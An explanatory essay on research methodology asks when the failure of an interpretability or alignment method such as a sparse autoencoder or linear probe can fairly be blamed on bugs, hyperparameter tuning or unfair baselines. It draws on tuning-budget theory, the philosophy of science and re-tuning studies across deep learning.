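# Blaming implementation, tuning or weak baselines when alignment and interpretability methods fail

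## What a failed experiment tests, and how the failure can be explained away

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Interpretability research examines the numbers a trained model computes on the way to an answer and tries to work out what they represent. Researchers in both fields test a new method against a baseline, a simpler or older method for the same job. When the new method loses, its defenders often answer that nobody has tested the idea itself yet, because the code had a bug, the settings were poor or the comparison was unfair. This answer is the implementation reply, where "implementation" means the code and practical choices that turn an idea into something that runs.

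*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting a language model to work a chosen concept into its answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, while sparse autoencoders, then among the most popular tools in interpretability, scored 0.165. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argued that this test underrated the autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen chose and labelled the autoencoders' components differently and got much higher scores, though still lower than prompting. Both teams may have reported their numbers correctly, but they disagree about whether the 0.165 is evidence against sparse autoencoders or only against one way of using them.

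The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, described the same difficulty early in the twentieth century. Newton's theory of light as a stream of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Léon Foucault's experiment gave the opposite result. But the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles. The experiment showed that there was an error somewhere in the theory or these assumptions, but, Duhem wrote, "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". He thought that physicists who cared enough could have built a projectile theory of light that agreed with Foucault's result. A machine-learning experiment likewise tests an idea together with the code, the hyperparameters (settings that the experimenter chooses and the model does not learn), the data, the metric and the baseline.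 Anyone who blames the idea for a low score is assuming that all the rest is sound.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as an activation vector $x$, a list of numbers, usually thousands of them.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading such a vector. It computes a weighted sum, $w \cdot x + b$, and a high sum is taken as a sign that some property is present. To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects activation vectors from harmful and harmless prompts, then fits $w$ and $b$ so that the sum is high for the harmful ones and low for the harmless ones. The researcher needs labelled examples and has to know in advance what to look for.

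A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, turns $x$ into $z$, which has one entry for each latent, as researchers call the units of an SAE. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the entries to zero. The decoder, on the right, holds a direction for every latent, scales each direction by the latent's entry in $z$ and adds them up. The sum $\hat{x}$ is a reconstruction of $x$. Training minimises

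$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0 .$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The other term encourages sparsity by counting the active latents, those with a nonzero entry. The hyperparameter $\lambda$ sets how much an extra active latent must reduce the reconstruction error to lower the total loss. L0 is the average number of latents active on each token. The main SAEs in Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments had about 131,000 latents each and an L0 of ten or eleven. On the word "pitcher" in a match report, the active latents might include one for baseball and another for people's occupations.

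A person or another language model labels the latents afterwards, by looking at texts on which a latent is active and writing a description. The loss doesn't reward latents for being understandable or for helping with a particular job, though researchers hope that sparsity will bring both. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even the reconstruction loss can mislead, because an SAE that captures one dominant direction accurately can have a good loss while getting much of the remaining activation wrong.

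Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations while it runs, most simply by adding a direction, $x' = x + \alpha w$. With an SAE, the direction is that of a chosen latent. Jørgensen and Hansen instead fix the latent's activation at a value $\alpha$ and put back whatever part of $x$ the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, this comes to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f ,$$

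where $z_f$ is the ordinary activation of latent $f$ and $d_f$ is its direction. If $f$ is a baseball latent and the user asks for a poem, the poem should turn to baseball. Too weak a push changes nothing, and too strong a push wrecks the text. Wu and colleagues found that, with every steering method, a stronger push made the model follow its instructions less well.

So researchers have to choose the strength, and they need separate data to do it. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions for each concept. They picked the strength that scored best on five of the instructions (the validation data) and reported its score on the other five (the test data). The best of 14 strengths on five instructions scores well partly by luck, so reporting the score from those same five would overstate how well the method works.

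The random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, is another source of luck. It typically determines an SAE's initial weights and the order of its training data, so two training runs that differ only in the seed can produce different latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when researchers rank latents by the effect of removing them, the ones that look most important often depend on the seed. Some methods have no training seed, such as a probe whose weights come from solving an equation directly. For methods that do have one, a failure or success on a single seed may be specific to that seed.

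### The forms of the reply

The clearest way to blame a failure on implementation is to point to a bug. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the activations of models that take both images and text reveal unsafe requests. Several of the team's scripts paired a list that had two entries per comparison with a list that had one, and the programming language silently cut the longer list to the length of the shorter. This put comparisons in the wrong split, so the training and test data were no longer properly separated. Fixing the bug changed the numbers only modestly but reversed the paper's central conclusion. The team caught it because they had written the code for the split twice, independently, and the two versions disagreed.

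*SafetyRepro* (2026) compares 612 scores on alignment benchmarks before and after fixes to the evaluation code. One bug had cut off the ends of long inputs, and another had made the code look for the model's answer only at the start of its response. Individual scores changed by as much as 0.51 points, but the average score changed by no more than 0.04 in any group, whether the scores were grouped by model, prompt template or number of worked examples in the prompt. A bug is therefore a plausible explanation for one surprising score, but a much weaker explanation for a pattern across hundreds.

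Finding a bug in a failed experiment doesn't show that the bug caused the failure. *Circuits Updates* (2024), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a bug in "ghost grads", an addition to SAE training meant to revive dead latents, which never become active. The bug caused every latent to be treated as dead at the start of training, but fixing it made the training loss worse. A defender of a method who finds an error in a critic's code therefore still has to correct it and rerun the experiment.

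Poor hyperparameters are harder to rule out as an explanation, because there are so many of them. One of Anthropic's recipes for training an SAE uses a learning rate of 0.00005 that falls to zero over the last fifth of training, 200,000 training steps, batches of 2,048 or 4,096 examples, a cap on the size of each update's gradient, and a $\lambda$ of 5 that builds up from zero over the first twentieth of the run. Anthropic offers several of these only as reasonable defaults, and varies the learning rate and number of steps with the scale of the run. Any failed SAE will have used at least one setting that someone would have chosen differently. There is some formal theory about the tuning budget, which is the number of settings a critic must try before poor tuning is no longer a plausible explanation.

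An SAE can also be well tuned by the usual metrics and still be worse for interpretation, which is what people build SAEs for. Anthropic's team once replaced the usual sparsity penalty with one based on the tanh function, which stops pushing down latents that are already strongly active. The resulting SAEs had a better trade-off, often by a wide margin, between L0 and how well the model performed when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. But their latents were much harder to interpret. The team varied both parameters of the penalty over a wide range and tried changes to the architecture, but could not fix the problem and put the idea aside.

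A defender may instead argue that the experiment used the wrong layer of the model, the wrong latent or the wrong training data. Jørgensen and Hansen's complaint is mainly of this kind, since they kept the same family of ready-made SAEs but changed how they picked and described the latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, raised a similar doubt about their own work in March 2025. Their probes built from SAE latents did worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar data. They suspected that the SAEs had not been trained on a chat model's own replies, so they retrained them on such replies before drawing a conclusion. Defenders can always object that a critic tested an older kind of SAE, because new kinds keep appearing. For example, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented the turn-averaged SAE in June.

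The remaining way to explain away a failure is to argue that the baseline was unfair. Jørgensen and Hansen write that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline, because developers train language models specifically to follow instructions. They are right about the training, but the objection matters little to someone who only wants to control a model's output. That person can use a prompt regardless of why it works, as Jørgensen and Hansen largely concede. The objection matters more to someone who wants to know whether a latent really corresponds to baseball, because they learn little about that from how well prompting works.

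Smith and colleagues describe a subtler advantage for the baseline. While inspecting SAE latents, they noticed that a latent that responded to question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones almost by itself, because only the harmless set contained questions. They cleaned up such accidental differences and trained the linear probe on the cleaner data, so the SAE contributed to the probe's win over it. They add that they could plausibly have found these flaws without an SAE, given more time, so the advantage may have been small.

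### The same argument against good news

Positive results can also be challenged, on the grounds that a method looked good only because the baseline was badly tuned or badly chosen. Smith and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers at Anthropic found that SAE probes had a slight advantage over linear probes in detecting biology-related misuse, because the SAE probes could take each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When other researchers added a stronger kind of probe, which learns which parts of the text to use, the SAE probes no longer had a systematic advantage. Their earlier advantage came from using the whole prompt, which probes without an SAE can also do.

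The objection that a method lost because it was badly implemented has the same logic as the objection that a method won because the baseline was badly run. Both attribute the gap between two scores to unequal effort. A researcher who accepts one kind of evidence for the first objection should accept it for the second.

Unequal tuning weakens a comparison only when the winning method got more of it. Anthropic found that two newer SAE designs, Gated and TopK, did significantly better than the standard one, and its researchers noted that they had optimised the newer designs less. That imbalance makes the result stronger, since more work on the newer designs could only have widened the gap.

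### When the test is at fault

Some defenders say that the test measured the wrong thing. People often confuse this with blaming the implementation, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If a bug or a bad setting caused the failure, fixing it should raise the score on the same test, whereas no fix will raise the score if the test itself is unsuitable.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their probes used the user's request or only the picture. They removed the request, retrained the probe and looked for a drop in its score. On two public safety benchmarks there was essentially none. The team then checked the labels, without using a model, and found that the picture alone determined the label in both benchmarks, because no image appeared as safe with one request and unsafe with another. Removing the request therefore could not have lowered any probe's score, so the result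 did not show that the probe ignored requests. A defender of probing might have blamed the choice of layer, but a better layer would not have changed the result.

They then had to show that their procedure could detect a drop where one was possible. They assembled 198 images, each paired with a harmless and a harmful request, and ran the same comparison. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe example above a random safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. On one of the two models, probes that had the request beat probes without it by 0.37 to 0.46. The model had encoded the request all along. (The new set turned out to have the opposite flaw: a probe that saw the request and a blank grey image did as well as one that saw the photograph.)

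### What would come out differently

Every experiment tests an idea together with other assumptions, such as that the method was implemented correctly, so a determined defender can save the idea from any result by blaming one of those assumptions. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, the philosopher Larry Laudan objects to the common inference that such a rescue is reasonable because it involves no contradiction.

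The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, by Kyle Stanford, describes two similar cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also tried to explain Mercury's unexpected orbit with an unseen planet, Vulcan, closer to the Sun. Vulcan didn't exist, and the anomaly remained until Einstein's general relativity explained it. The two excuses looked equally good beforehand, and both were respectable because each named something that ought to be visible if it was true.

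Anyone explaining why an alignment or interpretability method failed should likewise identify an observation that would turn out differently if the implementation were at fault than if the idea were.

Duhem compared a physicist looking for the cause of a failure to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient, and contrasted the doctor with a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each piece. People who work with software can often examine the pieces separately, as a watchmaker does. Zhang and colleagues had two sets of activations, supposedly from the same samples, that differed by as much as 370 units. One possible cause was that a sample's activations depended on the other samples in its batch. To test this, they ran 64 samples in four different arrangements and got identical activations every time. They then searched the saved file for an activation vector they already knew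 and found it stored under the wrong sample and the wrong layer. After they corrected this, the two sets differed only by rounding error.

Researchers often can't isolate which part of a method failed. Smith and colleagues listed several possible explanations for the poor performance of their SAE probes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. The SAE may have learned the right concepts imprecisely, or missed some of them. Or it may represent misleading patterns as well as genuine ones, so that a probe would be no more likely to rely on the genuine ones. They guessed that a combination of these explanations was responsible, and wrote that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

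These explanations lead to different predictions. If the concepts are blurred or missing, the gap to the linear probe should shrink as people train better SAEs. If misleading patterns are to blame, deleting the latents that carry them should help, and Smith and colleagues had in effect already done this when they cleaned their data. If harmful intent is not a simple combination of concepts, a gap should remain even with better training.

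## What theory says about tuning and fair comparison

A defender who blames poor hyperparameters is claiming that the method would have worked with settings the critic never tried. How plausible this is depends on how many settings the critic tried and how the critic chose them. We can settle part of this with elementary probability, and the remaining dispute is mostly about which settings belong in the search.

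### The best of several trials

Researchers usually train a method with several settings, keep the one with the best validation score and report how it does. The reported score therefore belongs to the best of several attempts, and it tends to rise with the number of attempts. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out by how much. Suppose a researcher draws $n$ settings independently at random from the search space. Let $V$ be the score of one random setting and $V_n^*$ the best of the $n$ scores. The best score is at most $v$ only if every score is at most $v$, so

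$$P(V_n^* \le v) = P(V \le v)^n .$$

The chance that the best score is exactly $v$ is $P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n$, and the expected best score is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\bigl(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\bigr).$$

Take a method A that scores 0.90 in a tenth of its settings and 0.70 in all the others, and a baseline B that scores 0.80 whatever its settings. All $n$ trials of A miss the good tenth with probability $0.9^n$, so A's expected best is

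$$0.70 \cdot 0.9^n + 0.90\,(1 - 0.9^n) = 0.70 + 0.20\,(1 - 0.9^n).$$

| Trials of A | Chance of finding a good setting | A's expected best | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.720 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.754 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 47% | 0.794 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.804 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.876 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.899 | 0.80 |

A passes B at the seventh trial. A critic who tries three settings of A has a 73% chance of seeing only scores of 0.70. That critic can honestly report that B won at a budget of three random trials and that someone with little time for tuning should use B, but not that A is worse at its best. A defender who tries thirty settings and finds the 0.90 can say that A beats B, but has to mention the thirty trials, because a reader who can run only five should still expect B to do better.

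Either of them could instead publish the whole curve of expected best score against number of trials. This takes no extra experiments, since the scores from the trials already run can be used to estimate the distribution of $V$.

Rankings in real comparisons can also change with the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a convolutional neural network on sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score up to about ten trials, and the network was ahead after that. They also re-examined a published finding that ELMo, a system that turns words into vectors, works better when left fixed than when trained further on the task. They got the same result with a budget of about six hours to a day. With ten days, further training gave better results, and with less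 than two hours it was better not to use ELMo at all.

Readers often can't tell where on such a curve a paper's result falls. Of 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. For one reading-comprehension model, they estimated that matching the published score would take 55 random trials, or about 18 days on one GPU. A critic who stopped after ten trials would probably have got a lower score and might have concluded that the method performed worse than reported.

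Unequal tuning budgets, as with Anthropic's Gated and TopK SAEs, cast doubt on a result only when the winning method had the larger budget. Blaming a method's failure on its implementation is therefore least convincing when the critic tuned that method more than the baseline.

Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee a fair comparison either. In the sentiment experiment, the network took 39 seconds to train on a graphics processor and logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, so an equal time budget would have allowed many more trials for logistic regression. Dodge and colleagues also point out that people who have used a method for years know roughly which settings work, and tuning budgets don't count this past effort. This puts new alignment methods at a disadvantage, because they are often compared with old, familiar tools such as linear probes.

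Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate of this curve in *Show Your Work* is too low on average. It treats the observed scores as the whole distribution and draws $n$ of them with replacement, so a draw can include the same trial twice and leave out the best one. In the example above, a researcher who ran seven trials of A and applied the formula at $n = 7$ would get 0.777 on average. The true value is 0.804, so the error would put A behind B when it is really ahead. Tang and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations based on real results, where the average estimate with 25 trials ranked a simple network above a recurrent one that was better.

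Their correction averages over sets of $n$ different trials. If $V_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th lowest of $B$ observed scores, the unbiased estimate is

$$\sum_{j=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\, V_{(j)} .$$

When $n = B$ this is just the best observed score, which is right on average but can be far off in any one experiment. Error bars don't reliably reveal the problem. Tang and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals with the bootstrap, a standard method that resamples the observed scores, but by $n = 20$ the intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Running many more trials than the budget one wants to describe is safer.

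### Fifty-nine random trials

Independent random trials also put a limit on how long a defender can go on saying "you did not tune enough". One trial misses the best-scoring 5% of the search space with probability 0.95, and $n$ trials all miss it with probability $0.95^n$. At $n = 59$ this is 0.048, so 59 trials give a better than 95% chance of hitting the best 5%. To have a chance of at least $1 - \delta$ of hitting the best fraction $p$, a researcher needs

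$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

For the same 95% chance of reaching the best tenth, you need 29 trials, and for the best hundredth you need 299. The formula doesn't depend on the number of hyperparameters, so 59 trials give the same chance of reaching the best twentieth with twenty hyperparameters as with two.

Suppose a critic has run 59 such trials and none came close to the baseline. A defender who accepts the search space now has to believe either that the critic had bad luck that happens less than one time in twenty, or that good settings take up less than a twentieth of the space. Conceding that good settings are so rare is serious if the method is meant for practical use, since other users will also struggle to find one. It is less damaging if the question is scientific. An SAE that reveals real structure in a model at only one setting in a thousand still reveals it, and 59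 trials would find that setting only about 6% of the time.

The bound also says nothing about scores. The best 5% of settings may all be much worse than the single best one.

A more common defense is that the good settings lay outside the search space. If a critic tries learning rates between 0.01 and 0.1 and the method needs 0.0005, more trials in that range won't find it. Jørgensen and Hansen's complaint about *AxBench* is of this kind, since trying more steering strengths would not have tested a different way of choosing the latents.

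Two researchers can agree on the range but disagree about how to sample it. Dodge and colleagues drew the convolutional network's learning rate from between 0.000001 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, which gives each factor of ten an equal share of the trials. The best value was 0.0008. On this scale, a fifth of the trials land between 0.0001 and 0.001. If they had sampled the same range evenly, fewer than one trial in a hundred would have landed there, and 59 trials would have had only about a 41% chance of including even one value from that interval. "The best 5% of the search space" means 5% as measured by the sampling method, so a critic who relies on the bound should report the method as well as the range.

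Noise causes a different problem, because a researcher can try a good setting and fail to recognise it. Suppose half of the training runs with A's good settings fail and score 0.70. The chance of success on each trial then drops from a tenth to a twentieth, and A's expected best doesn't pass B until the fourteenth trial. Noise can also make bad settings look good. If a method's true performance is 0.70 at every setting, but its validation scores vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 59 scores will average about 0.815, apparently ahead of B. A fresh test of the winning setting will bring the score back to 0.70.

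Stronger theorems about tuning exist, but they don't establish how many SAEs a critic should train before giving up. *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) gives guarantees for tuning several hyperparameters at once. Its bounds concern how many example problems a researcher needs to learn settings that will also work on new problems of the same kind. The sharper bounds require the loss to have a particular algebraic structure. The paper applies the theory to variants of the lasso, a form of linear regression.

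### Two searches with opposite conclusions

The choice of search space can decide a comparison even when researchers on both sides are careful and honest. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) call this hyperparameter deception in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*. They define a procedure for comparing two methods as deceptive if it could lead a researcher to conclude that one method is better, but could also lead the same researcher to conclude that it isn't, given a different search space or different random draws.

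Their example concerns optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training. An influential 2017 paper by Ashia Wilson and colleagues had found that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) produced more accurate image classifiers than Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. Cooper and colleagues repeated one of its experiments, searching over learning rates and leaving Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults, and SGD again did better. When they also searched over Adam's hyperparameter $\epsilon$, the difference essentially disappeared. The confidence intervals reflected only the variation within each search, not the effect of choosing a different search. Both searches were also fully reproducible, so rerunning either one would have led to the same conclusion as before.

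Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been, plus a constant $\epsilon$ that is normally tiny. If $\epsilon$ is enormous, the running estimate hardly matters, and Adam takes nearly the same steps as SGD with momentum, a variant that carries over part of each previous step. In a later experiment, Cooper and colleagues settled on values of $\epsilon$ between $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$. With values that large, it would be surprising if Adam did not match SGD with momentum. Someone who thinks adaptive step sizes are harmful could reasonably object that the search improved Adam's results by effectively turning off the adaptation. More trials can't resolve that objection, because it is about how far a method can change before it stops being the same method. Defenders of alignment methods face the same question when they replace one component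 after another until the score improves.

To make the idea of "could" precise, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who wants to mislead a researcher. The demon can run any allowed search with any random seed, and can throw away the results it doesn't like, but it has only a limited amount of computing time $t$. Write $\Diamond_t$ for "the demon can bring it about within expected time $t$" and $\mathcal{B}p$ for "the researcher concludes $p$". A procedure is safe from deception if

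$$\neg\,(\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}p \wedge \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg p).$$

In words, the demon must not be able to produce both conclusions at will. The basic defence is a sceptical researcher, who concludes $p$ only if an ordinary researcher would conclude it from the same results and the demon could not have led the ordinary researcher to conclude $\neg p$. This works because if the demon could make the sceptic conclude either $p$ or $\neg p$, there would be a contradiction. The first implies that the demon cannot lead the ordinary researcher to $\neg p$, and the second implies that it can.

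This defence is hard to use directly, since it requires knowing everything that the demon could do. Cooper and colleagues therefore offer a version for random search. The researcher runs $K \times R$ random trials, divides them into $R$ groups of $K$, draws a conclusion from each group separately and accepts only what every group supports. They prove that this is safe if

$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}} .$$

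The number $\gamma$ limits how much the allowed ways of sampling may differ, so that no setting is more than $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely under one as under another. The required number of groups grows only with the square root of the demon's time, so an honest researcher can guard against a demon with far more computing power.

The guarantee depends heavily on $\gamma$. For example, assume the demon has time for 10,000 trials and the researcher runs trials in groups of ten. If $\gamma = 0.1$, the permitted probabilities differ by at most about 11%, and the researcher needs 53 groups, or 530 trials. If $\gamma = 1$, they can differ by a factor of 2.7, and the researcher needs about 4,700 groups, or 47,000 trials, which is more than the demon has. If one side fixes a hyperparameter at its default and the other searches over it, as in the Adam example, $\gamma$ is infinite and the theorem doesn't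 apply. The theorem is therefore useful only when people roughly agree about the search space, and most implementation replies come from people who disagree about it.

Cooper and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the search space first. They moved the range for $\epsilon$ until Adam's performance began to get worse, then ran the defended search with 200 trials for each optimizer. They also relaxed the rule by repeatedly drawing 11 results, taking the majority verdict and counting how often each verdict came up. In 78.8% of the draws, the verdict was that SGD did not beat Adam. That is enough to accept the conclusion if a researcher requires 75% agreement, but at 80% the researcher can't conclude anything.

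Even the full defence guarantees only consistency, so the conclusion could be false. Still, the advice to widen each range until performance drops at the edges is useful to any critic. If the best setting lies well inside the range, a defender can't simply say that the right value was just outside it. The defender would have to argue that performance recovers beyond the drop, or that the critic left out a hyperparameter.

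### The experimenters' regress

All of this assumes that the code does what the researchers think it does. The sociologist Harry Collins, who followed the search for gravitational waves from 1972, argued that in new areas of science nobody can check such an assumption without already knowing the answer. He set out the argument in a 1975 paper and later named it the experimenters' regress, as he recalls in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2016). Scientists trust a result if it comes from a properly working apparatus, but they judge whether the apparatus works properly by whether it gives correct results. If they disagree about what the correct result is, they can't use it to decide whose apparatus works.

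Collins's main case was the American physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed to have detected gravitational waves, the faint ripples predicted by Einstein's theory of gravity. According to a University of Pittsburgh seminar handout, Weber's detector was a large aluminium bar that a passing wave would set vibrating, with crystals to turn the vibration into an electrical signal. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber's critics concluded that there were no waves of that strength. But a detector may also find nothing because it is a bad detector, and Collins argued that the six experiments did not count as true replications of Weber's. In his view, scientists escape the circle by negotiating, partly under the influence of careers and social interests, rather than by following rules of evidence.

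The implementation reply has the same structure. When a critic runs a method and it fails, the critic concludes that the method doesn't work, while the defender concludes that the critic ran it incompetently. If a good score is the only accepted sign of competence, no failure can count against the method.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists can test an apparatus on something other than the effect in dispute. For example, a new spectrometer should reproduce the known spectrum of hydrogen before anyone trusts it on an unknown substance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, which Franklin, himself a party to the argument, wrote with Slobodan Perovic, describes how this worked in Weber's case. The critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them. Weber's method of analysis could not detect such pulses, whether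 he or his critics used it. The critics also exchanged data and programs, and when they applied Weber's method to their own data, they still found no waves. Weber admitted that a programming error had produced spurious matches between his two detectors. He had also reported matches between recordings that were in fact made four hours apart.

Collins argues on his Cardiff University page that Weber could have resisted the calibration for longer by refusing to accept electrostatic pulses as a stand-in for gravitational waves, since a detector might respond to one and not the other. Weber did suggest that real waves might come in longer pulses than expected, which his method would be better at finding. The critics then searched for long pulses and found none. Franklin writes in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* that virtually all physicists had rejected Weber's claim by around 1975. Weber defended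 it until he died in 2000.

Franklin's argument is stronger. Collins is right that a determined person can reject any stand-in, but they have to name a difference between the stand-in and the real thing, and the critics could test the difference that Weber named. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), adds that calibration needn't be circular, because it relies on earlier assumptions that scientists hold tentatively and can revise when results go against them. Collins himself describes a case in which the circularity never arose. The physicist Harrison had great trouble building a copy of a certain laser, even though he had experience with such lasers and knew the experts. But nobody ever disputed whether the laser was working, because a working one could vaporise concrete.

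Part of Collins's argument doesn't apply to machine learning. He stressed how hard it is to build a second apparatus that works like the first, since much of an experimenter's skill never gets written down. But a critic of an SAE or a probe can download and run the defender's code and trained weights, so the defender can't blame the critic for rebuilding the method badly. If the results differ on the same inputs, the two sides can compare intermediate values to find the step where the difference begins. An exact rerun shows that both sides are testing the same implementation. It also repeats every bug and poor setting, so it can't show whether that implementation is a fair version of the idea.

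How much of the regress remains depends on what the method is for. Steering is fairly close to Harrison's laser. If steering with a baseball latent works, the model's poem turns to baseball, and even people who disagree about SAEs can see that it did. Claims about which concepts a model uses internally are closer to Weber's case. Nobody has an independent list of those concepts, so when an SAE fails to find one, the SAE may be poor or the model may not represent the concept that way.

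Calibration carries over well from physics and is often easier here, because researchers can plant a signal of exactly known form, as they do when they test SAEs on synthetic data. Zhang and colleagues similarly used their 198 images to show that their probes could register the influence of a user's request when the data allowed it. Before that check, the lack of any drop on the public benchmarks could have meant either that the request had no influence or that the probes couldn't detect it.

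Collins's objection also applies here, because synthetic data may differ from a real model's activations in some way that matters. A defender who raises this objection should name the difference so that the critic can build it into the next test, as Weber's critics did with long pulses. Likewise, a critic who reports that a method failed should show that the same code, with the same settings, succeeds on a case where both sides agree success is possible.

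Tuning poses a special difficulty for Franklin's answer, because researchers tune a method on the same task they later use to judge it. Physicists sometimes face a similar problem. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, argues that calibration and measurement are closely linked there, but that the regress still doesn't follow. In machine learning, the usual protection is the split between validation and test data.

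### Tuning on the test set

A researcher who worries about having tuned too little may make the opposite error and keep tuning until the test score looks right, which produces good results that are partly luck. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much harm this does. For each run, they randomly split a dataset into training, validation and test parts, drew 30 random settings and trained a model with each. They then compared the test scores of the model that did best on the validation data and the model that did best on the test data. Both came from the same 30 models and the same split, so any difference was due to the rule for picking. They did this 30 times for each of eight models on each of five image and language benchmarks, which required training 36,000 models.

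Using the test set for selection raised the score in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain was between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and between 1.26 and 2.81 points on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. In 35 of the 40 combinations, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

Tuning on the test set changed the rankings more when only one model was tuned that way. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all eight models on the test set, the order of their average scores across runs stayed the same on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, two adjacent models swapped places, but the gap between them was far smaller than the run-to-run variation. The top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. When they tuned one model on the test set and its rivals on validation data, that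 model overtook at least one rival in 18 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. On RTE, for example, the language model BERT rose from fifth place to third.

A weak-baseline charge is strong if researchers tuned the winning method on the test data but didn't tune the baseline on it. If they tuned both on it, the published scores are too high, but the ranking may well be sound. A defender who shows that a critic looked at the test set must therefore also show that doing so gave the critic's baseline an advantage.

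These reassuring results may not carry over to alignment research. The gains were largest on the smallest dataset, RTE, which has 2,767 examples, and smallest on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000. The benchmarks differed in other ways too, but luck generally matters more when there are fewer test examples, and some alignment tests are far smaller. *AxBench*, for example, used five test instructions per concept, though it averaged over many concepts and did not tune on those five. Fregonara and colleagues also used random search, in which one test score has no influence on the next setting. They warn that a person who tunes a method by hand, checking each test score before deciding what to try next, could inflate the result more.

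## Studies that re-tune the baseline across deep learning

To test whether a weak baseline explains a new method's published advantage over an old one, researchers can tune the old method as carefully as the new one and repeat the comparison. Unequal tuning accounts for whatever part of the gap closes, and any remaining gap needs another explanation. Researchers have run such studies in many areas of deep learning since the late 2010s, and the results show how large a gap poor tuning can create.

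### Gains that disappeared

An early case involved the LSTM, the standard network for language before transformers. Two newer designs had beaten it, and their inventors credited the more complex architecture. According to *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026), Melis and colleagues found that the gains had come from more careful tuning, and that the standard LSTM did best when every design was tuned with the same care.

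Other teams soon found much the same in different areas. Lucic and colleagues (2018) re-tuned generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images by training two networks against each other. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues (2019) studied recommender systems, and Musgrave and colleagues (2020) studied metric learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) studied domain generalization, which aims to build models that work on data from unfamiliar sources. Rice and colleagues (2020) studied adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist inputs altered to fool it.

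| Study | Original claim | What the team re-tuned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues | Two newer designs beat the standard LSTM | All the designs, under one protocol | The standard LSTM did best |
| Lucic and colleagues | Newer GANs make better images than the original | All the GANs, with a large search for each | Most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original |
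| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | Neural networks recommend better than older methods | Simple older methods | Simple methods often beat most of the neural ones that the team could reproduce |
| Musgrave and colleagues | New loss functions had greatly raised accuracy | Old and new loss functions, on the same network | The gains were marginal at best |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Special training methods beat ordinary training on unfamiliar data | Ordinary training and the special methods | Ordinary training did about as well as any |
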